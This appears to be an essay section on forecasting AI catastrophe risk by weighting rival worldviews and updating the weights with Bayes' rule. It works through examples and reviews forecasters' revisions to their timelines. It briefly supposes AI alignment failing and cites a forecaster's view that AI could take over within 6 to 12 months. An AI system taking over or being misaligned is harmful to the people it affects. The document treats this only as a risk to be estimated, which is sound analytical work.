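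The two sides also disagree about whether the weights are probabilities. Bommer and Scherbaum, in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubt that the branches of real logic trees are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that the rules of probability are an obstacle only for people who think a branch has to be "true". A weight can instead be read as the probability that a branch is the one analysts should use. This reading also helps with worldviews about AI, because nobody expects *AI 2027* or *AI as Normal Technology* to be correct in every detail, but one of them can still be the better guide to the risk.

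Zanetti accepts that experts have degrees of confidence but doubts that these justify precise weights. Panels often give only verbal judgments, which someone else turns into numbers, and this can push the mean up or down. Zanetti would instead report ranges of probabilities along with how confident the experts are in each range, and require more confidence when the stakes are higher. This criticism is more serious for AI, where the mean depends heavily on the pessimistic weight, which nobody can check against a catalog of past events.

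### Reporting a mixture

A forecaster should report the weights first, then the risk under each worldview, then the mean, and should say whether the weights are personal probabilities or shares of a survey sample. The forecaster can add a geometric mean or a median to describe typical opinion, but should not present either as the probability of catastrophe.

The weights should be ranges, because they usually affect the mean most and have the least evidence behind them. If the pessimistic weight in the three-step example could reasonably be from 0.1 to 0.3, the mean ranges from 5.9% to 15.8%. Varying the optimistic risk by the same factor, from 0.5% to 1.5%, moves the mean by less than one percentage point.

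Readers who disagree with the weights can then substitute their own, which they could not do if they had only the 10.9% mean. If the pessimistic worldview has weight *w*, the mean in the example is 1% plus 49.4 percentage points times *w*, so a reader who gives that worldview a 5% chance would put the risk at 3.5%.

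## Whether new evidence should reweight worldviews or adjust parameters

The weights usually affect a mixture's mean more than anything else does, so a forecaster needs a rule for changing them as evidence arrives. A forecaster who sees AI improve faster than expected could give the pessimistic worldview more weight, but could also bring forward the dates inside both worldviews, or decide that neither was right and add a new one. These responses affect the risk estimate differently, because reweighting changes beliefs about takeoff and alignment as well as timelines.

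### Updating by likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives the new weights. For two worldviews, it is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one worldview than under the other. In the three-step example, the weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give the pessimistic worldview odds of 1 to 4. An observation that is twice as likely under that worldview doubles the odds to 2 to 4, or a weight of 0.33. The overall risk rises from 10.9% to 17.5%, while the risk under each worldview stays the same, at 50.4% for the pessimistic one and 1% for the optimistic one.

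The ratio of an observation's probabilities under two worldviews determines how much it changes their relative weights. An event with probabilities of 2% and 1% has the same effect as one with probabilities of 80% and 40%. Weak evidence can also add up. Five independent observations, each 1.5 times as likely under the pessimistic worldview, have a combined ratio of 7.6 and raise that worldview's weight from 20% to 65%.

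### When news about timelines should change beliefs about alignment

Suppose the forecaster learns only that transformative AI has arrived by 2050. This had a probability of 0.9 under the pessimistic worldview and 0.5 under the optimistic one, so the likelihood ratio is 1.8 and the weight on the pessimistic worldview rises to 31%. A catastrophe now requires only the last two steps. The probability that both happen is 56% under the pessimistic worldview and 2% under the optimistic one, so the overall risk is 18.8%. A forecaster with three independent parameters would instead multiply the average probabilities of the last two steps and get 7.0%.

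The risk rises from 10.9% to 18.8% partly because one of the three steps has happened, which would raise it to 12.8% even if the weights stayed the same. Reweighting adds the other 6 percentage points. It also raises the average probability that alignment fails from 22% to 29%, although the forecaster has learned nothing about alignment itself.

Reweighting worldviews is reasonable if a common cause links the steps. If AI arrives early because intelligence has the simple core that Byrnes describes, that core also makes a fast takeoff and hard alignment more likely. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE [software engineering] tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt similarly thinks that short timelines go with fast takeoff. His first milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. If that happens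 before 2035, his median estimate is that AI will beat top experts about 1.75 years later. He would expect a shorter wait if it happened in mid-2028.

Reweighting worldviews because advanced AI arrived early would be a mistake if only mood or deference linked the pessimists' beliefs about timelines and alignment. The early arrival would show that the pessimists were right about timelines, but it would be evidence about alignment only if the same good judgment had led them to both conclusions.

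How much an early arrival should reweight the worldviews also depends on its cause. Suppose that AI arrives early because investors paid for far more hardware than anyone expected, and that such a boom was equally likely under both worldviews. Once the forecaster knows about the boom, the early date may no longer favor either worldview.

The optimistic worldview may also no longer imply that transformative AI will arrive late. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, describes this shift among skeptics of existential risk. If both worldviews gave transformative AI by 2050 a probability of 0.9, its arrival by then would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the pessimistic weight would stay at 20% and the remaining risk would be 12.8%.

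### Adjusting parameters and weights together

A worldview usually contains a range of possible values for each parameter. Suppose the optimistic worldview's 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050 is an average of two equally likely versions, one in which current methods are enough and one in which AI needs new methods. When transformative AI arrives, the weights change as follows:

| | Weight before | Probability of arrival by 2050 | Weight after |
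|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 20% | 90% | 31% |
| Optimistic, current methods are enough | 40% | 90% | 62% |
| Optimistic, AI needs new methods | 40% | 10% | 7% |

Most of the change happens inside the optimistic worldview, where the two versions started equal and one ends up nine times as probable as the other. Its total weight falls only from 80% to 69%. The forecaster therefore doesn't have to choose between adjusting parameters and reweighting worldviews, because one application of Bayes' rule does both. The probability that worldview *k* gives to evidence *E* is the average over its possible parameter values θ:

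P(E given *k*) = Σ P(E given θ and *k*) × P(θ given *k*)

This average must use the worldview's probabilities for θ from before the evidence arrived. Afterwards, an optimist might say that the version with current methods was the optimistic worldview all along. The arrival would then seem as likely under optimism as under pessimism, and the optimistic worldview would keep its 80%. Pessimists can make the same mistake when a predicted disaster doesn't occur, by saying they had always expected it later.

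Adjusting a parameter to fit new evidence is easiest when the parameter is important and nobody can measure it well. One example is the acceleration of time horizons in the AI Futures Project's model, for which METR (2026) sees little data. Someone could choose its value afterwards to fit almost any date. But a worldview that allowed for almost any date in advance must have given each one a low probability, and Bayes' rule uses that low probability when reweighting the worldview.

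### How forecasters have revised their estimates

Cotra, Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project have explained many of their revisions in enough detail to sort them by type. Most changed a parameter or added a hypothesis:

| Revision | Before | After | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2022: median date for transformative AI | About 2050 | About 2040 | Lower bar and new hypothesis |
| Greenblatt, August 2025: chance that AI fully automates AI research by the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% | Reweighting |
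| AI Futures Project, December 2025: time until AI fully automates coding | Model behind *AI 2027* | 3 to 5 years longer | Parameters |
| Greenblatt, early 2026: same forecast as in August | 15% | About 26% | New hypothesis |
| Cotra, early 2026: time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | Over 100 hours | Parameter |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026: Lifland's median for an Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | Parameters |
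| AI Futures Project, August 2026: same forecast as in April | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | New hypotheses |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026: Kokotajlo's forecast for a superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 | Likely in 2027 | Parameters and simpler models |

Cotra's 2022 revision combined several changes. One was a lower and more specific bar for transformative AI, which changes the question and so needs no new evidence. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) warns that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the median wait. The 2022 revision also added a "GPT-N" anchor for the possibility that a much larger version of a language model like GPT-3 would be enough. Giving more weight to the original short-horizon anchor would not have had the same effect, because that anchor mostly assumed longer horizons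 than a model needs to predict the next word.

Greenblatt's 2025 revision of his timelines is the clearest case of reweighting. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that METR's time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt nevertheless moved toward later dates, because he had given substantial weight to the possibility that progress in 2025 would be much faster still. He shifted weight toward steady progress, which raised his probability of full automation between the start of 2029 and the start of 2033 from 25% to 30%. One reader suggested that OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. If so, an unimpressive release was fairly likely even if progress inside the company was fast, so the likelihood ratio was closer to 1.

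Six months later, Greenblatt reversed the change. He had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked programming tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be about 20 times as long. On such tasks, AI can write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes. A single time horizon could not represent this difference, so Greenblatt began to forecast easily checked tasks separately. He also expected a larger increase in training compute. The 2025 revision was equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 0.53 and the 2026 revision to one of 2.0, so together they moved him only from 25% to 26%.

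In early 2026, Cotra changed a parameter, the length of tasks AI was expected to handle by December, but kept a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, explains that in February METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December. Other forecasters had thought the 10% chance of full automation a bit high, and after the new results it seemed about right again. Cotra didn't go higher because AI still seemed worse than human researchers at judgment and creativity, which a time horizon for programming doesn't measure.

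The AI Futures Project first moved toward later dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes much of this December 2025 change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before fully automating coding. By November 2026, the speed-up the group inferred from METR's report on Anthropic was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, so the older, more aggressive assumption had been more accurate on this point.

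In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measured progress was at about 65% of the scenario's predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff in the scenario would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Rescaling the dates this way adjusts a parameter and leaves the rest of the worldview unchanged. A full update would also reduce the worldview's weight relative to any rival that had predicted the slower pace.

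The April changes were more specific. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from 3 years to 1 year. If the doubling time stays at 4 months, the lower requirement removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or a little over six months. In August the group added the uplift and revenue anchors, but its dates moved only slightly.

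In November, Lifland and colleagues kept their model but discarded simulated runs that didn't match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. This applies Bayes' rule to the parameters and assumes the model's structure is right. The remaining runs gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, meaning an AI that a company would rather have without human researchers than have the best human researchers without AI. Requiring the runs to also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May gave later dates, because the two figures together implied slower growth than most of the remaining runs had. The group also used several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

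The forecasts in the table all concern what AI will be able to do and when, not alignment. Using these revisions to change a belief about alignment therefore requires an argument for how AI's capabilities or their timing bear on alignment.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found one question to test their views on takeoff. In November 2021 they each gave a probability that AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano published the terms the following February. Christiano's probability was below 8% and Yudkowsky's was above 16%. If AI succeeded, Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.

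In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Yudkowsky won, but the agreed evidence was modest. It would raise a weight from 20% to 33%, as in the example above. If AI had failed, the likelihood ratio of 84 to 92 would have lowered the weight only to 18.6%.

Christiano had also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. These changes are equivalent to likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3. He expected to change his mind less if AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, and neither system solved that problem, which was the sixth.

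The result also fits a gradual takeoff reasonably well, since Google DeepMind's systems had already scored one point below the gold threshold in 2024. Yudkowsky's probability did not follow directly from the premise that a small addition to a design can produce general intelligence. Someone who expected steady but rapid progress could have given a higher probability.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had both thought a gold medal unlikely, so a forecaster who considered only their two worldviews would have missed the main lesson. Suppose the forecaster had given each worldview a weight of 45% and the remaining 10% to a third, which put the chance of gold at 60%. After the result, Yudkowsky's weight would fall slightly to 43%, even though he won the bet, while Christiano's would fall to 21% and the third view's would rise to 36%.

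### Evidence that both sides expected

Evidence can't distinguish between worldviews that predicted it equally well. The worldviews in *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both allow for AI matching human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2028, so if that happens, the likelihood ratio between them will be close to 1, however impressive the result.

Some disagreements have a clearer test. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20%. If Kokotajlo's figure is taken as 50%, someone who started with equal weights on the two views should give Kokotajlo's 71% if the explosion happens before 2029 and 38% if it doesn't. But Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagree about how well future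 AI will treat people, and the date of an explosion would not settle that.

METR's November report on Anthropic is harder to interpret. It found that AI capabilities at the company had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated how much AI would have to speed up researchers to explain this. Because better algorithms are only one source of progress, they would have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of labor, so labor would have to be 4 to 9 times as productive. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra estimated that labor is about 10 times as productive today. Anthropic's staff had informally reported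 a figure of about 12 times.

Tadepalli thinks a large part of the acceleration came from more computing power for experiments. Doubling that computing power relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI, and a company whose researchers were becoming more productive would have good reason to buy more. Tadepalli also doubts the staff's figures. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies a speed-up factor of only about 1.3.

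If Tadepalli is right, the reported acceleration was fairly likely even without a huge increase in researchers' productivity. METR saw evidence that it redacted from the public report, so its attribution deserves some weight, but outsiders cannot calculate the likelihood ratio with any precision.

The report can also favor different worldviews on different questions. AI that speeds up research before it can replace researchers fits Christiano's premise that useful but weaker systems come first, so it supports earlier dates but not a sudden jump. A gradual takeoff can still be short and dangerous. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

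Mowshowitz also complains that many of the people who changed their timelines were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. Bayes' rule supports the complaint. Under the rule, today's weight on a worldview equals the probability-weighted average of its possible future weights, so anyone who expects the next report to make them more pessimistic should already be more pessimistic. In the three-step example, the pessimistic weight is 20% today. It rises to 31% if transformative AI arrives by 2050 (58% probability) and falls to 4.8% if it doesn't (42%), which averages to 20%.

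Updates should therefore go in both directions. Tadepalli finds people's reactions to the METR report "suspiciously asymmetric" and points to Google DeepMind's return to the frontier as evidence that AI-assisted research has not yet given DeepMind's rivals a decisive lead.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the observations are independent under each worldview. In the three-step example, two independent observations, each with a ratio of 2, raise the weight on the pessimistic worldview from 20% to 50%, and the risk to 25.7%. If the second observation repeats the first, the weight should rise only to 33% and the risk to 17.5%.

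Several of the methods in the AI Futures Project's November update rely on data from Anthropic, including METR's findings, Anthropic employees' reports of their own productivity, and the company's record of how much research it has automated. An unusual year at Anthropic, or a shared bias among its staff, could affect all of these, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among data from several companies would be.

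It is sometimes legitimate to use one AI system as evidence about two parameters. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 contributed to Kokotajlo's shorter estimate of the doubling time, and it also impressed him enough to lower his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Its measured time horizon is evidence about the trend, while its usefulness at that horizon is evidence about how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo would be double-counting only if the system had impressed him because its time horizon was long.

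Forecasters can also mistake a consequence of what they already assumed for new evidence. In 2026, Greenblatt thought that AI had become more useful for research, which meant that full automation was closer and that progress toward it would be faster. But his earlier forecast had already assumed that progress would speed up as AI approached full automation, so he warned against counting the faster progress as a separate reason for earlier dates.

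### When every worldview is wrong

Bayes' rule divides weight only among the worldviews a forecaster has listed, even if all of them are false. The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, the weight then ends up on whichever false model is closest to the truth. The closest model is the one with the lowest value of D, the function that Rosenberg and colleagues used to score cruxes, where *q* is the true probability and *p* is the model's.

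Suppose that half of all AI milestones arrive by their deadlines. One worldview gave each milestone a 20% chance of doing so and the other gave it 70%. After 50 milestones, 25 of them on time, the likelihood ratio in favor of the second worldview is

(0.7/0.2)^25 × (0.3/0.8)^25 ≈ 900

A forecaster who started with equal weights and applied Bayes' rule correctly would now give the second worldview a weight of 99.9%, even though it is false. The mixture's forecast for the next milestone would have risen from 45% to 70%, further from the true figure of 50%.

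Discounting the evidence only delays this. Taking the square root of the likelihood ratio reduces it from 900 to 30, but one worldview still gets a weight of 97%. Stacking instead chooses the weights that would have made the mixture's past forecasts most accurate. Here those weights are 0.4 and 0.6, which produce the correct forecast of 50%. But they are not probabilities that each worldview is true, so the forecaster can't use them to average the worldviews' risks of catastrophe.

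Accuracy on one question is also a poor reason to trust a worldview on another. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic about its pace. Weighting people by this record would give company leaders a lot of influence over a forecaster's timelines. It would be a mistake to give them the same influence over beliefs about alignment, because the record doesn't test those beliefs.

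A better safeguard is to check how probable the evidence was under each worldview, as well as which worldview made it more probable. The AI Futures Project's August distributions did badly on this check, since they all gave November's speed-up a probability below 4%. Discarding the runs that didn't match the speed-up leaves only a few unusual ones, in which one wrong parameter may be compensating for another.

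Suppose a forecaster had reserved 5% of the weight for the possibility that the model was missing something important, and gave a speed-up this large a 30% chance in that case. If the model gave it a 4% chance, observing the speed-up would raise the reserved weight to 28%. The simpler extrapolations could supply date forecasts for that share, but not a risk estimate. In the three-step example, if a new worldview received the 28% weight, the overall risk would be 8% if that worldview implied a risk of 1%, and 22% if it implied 50.4%.
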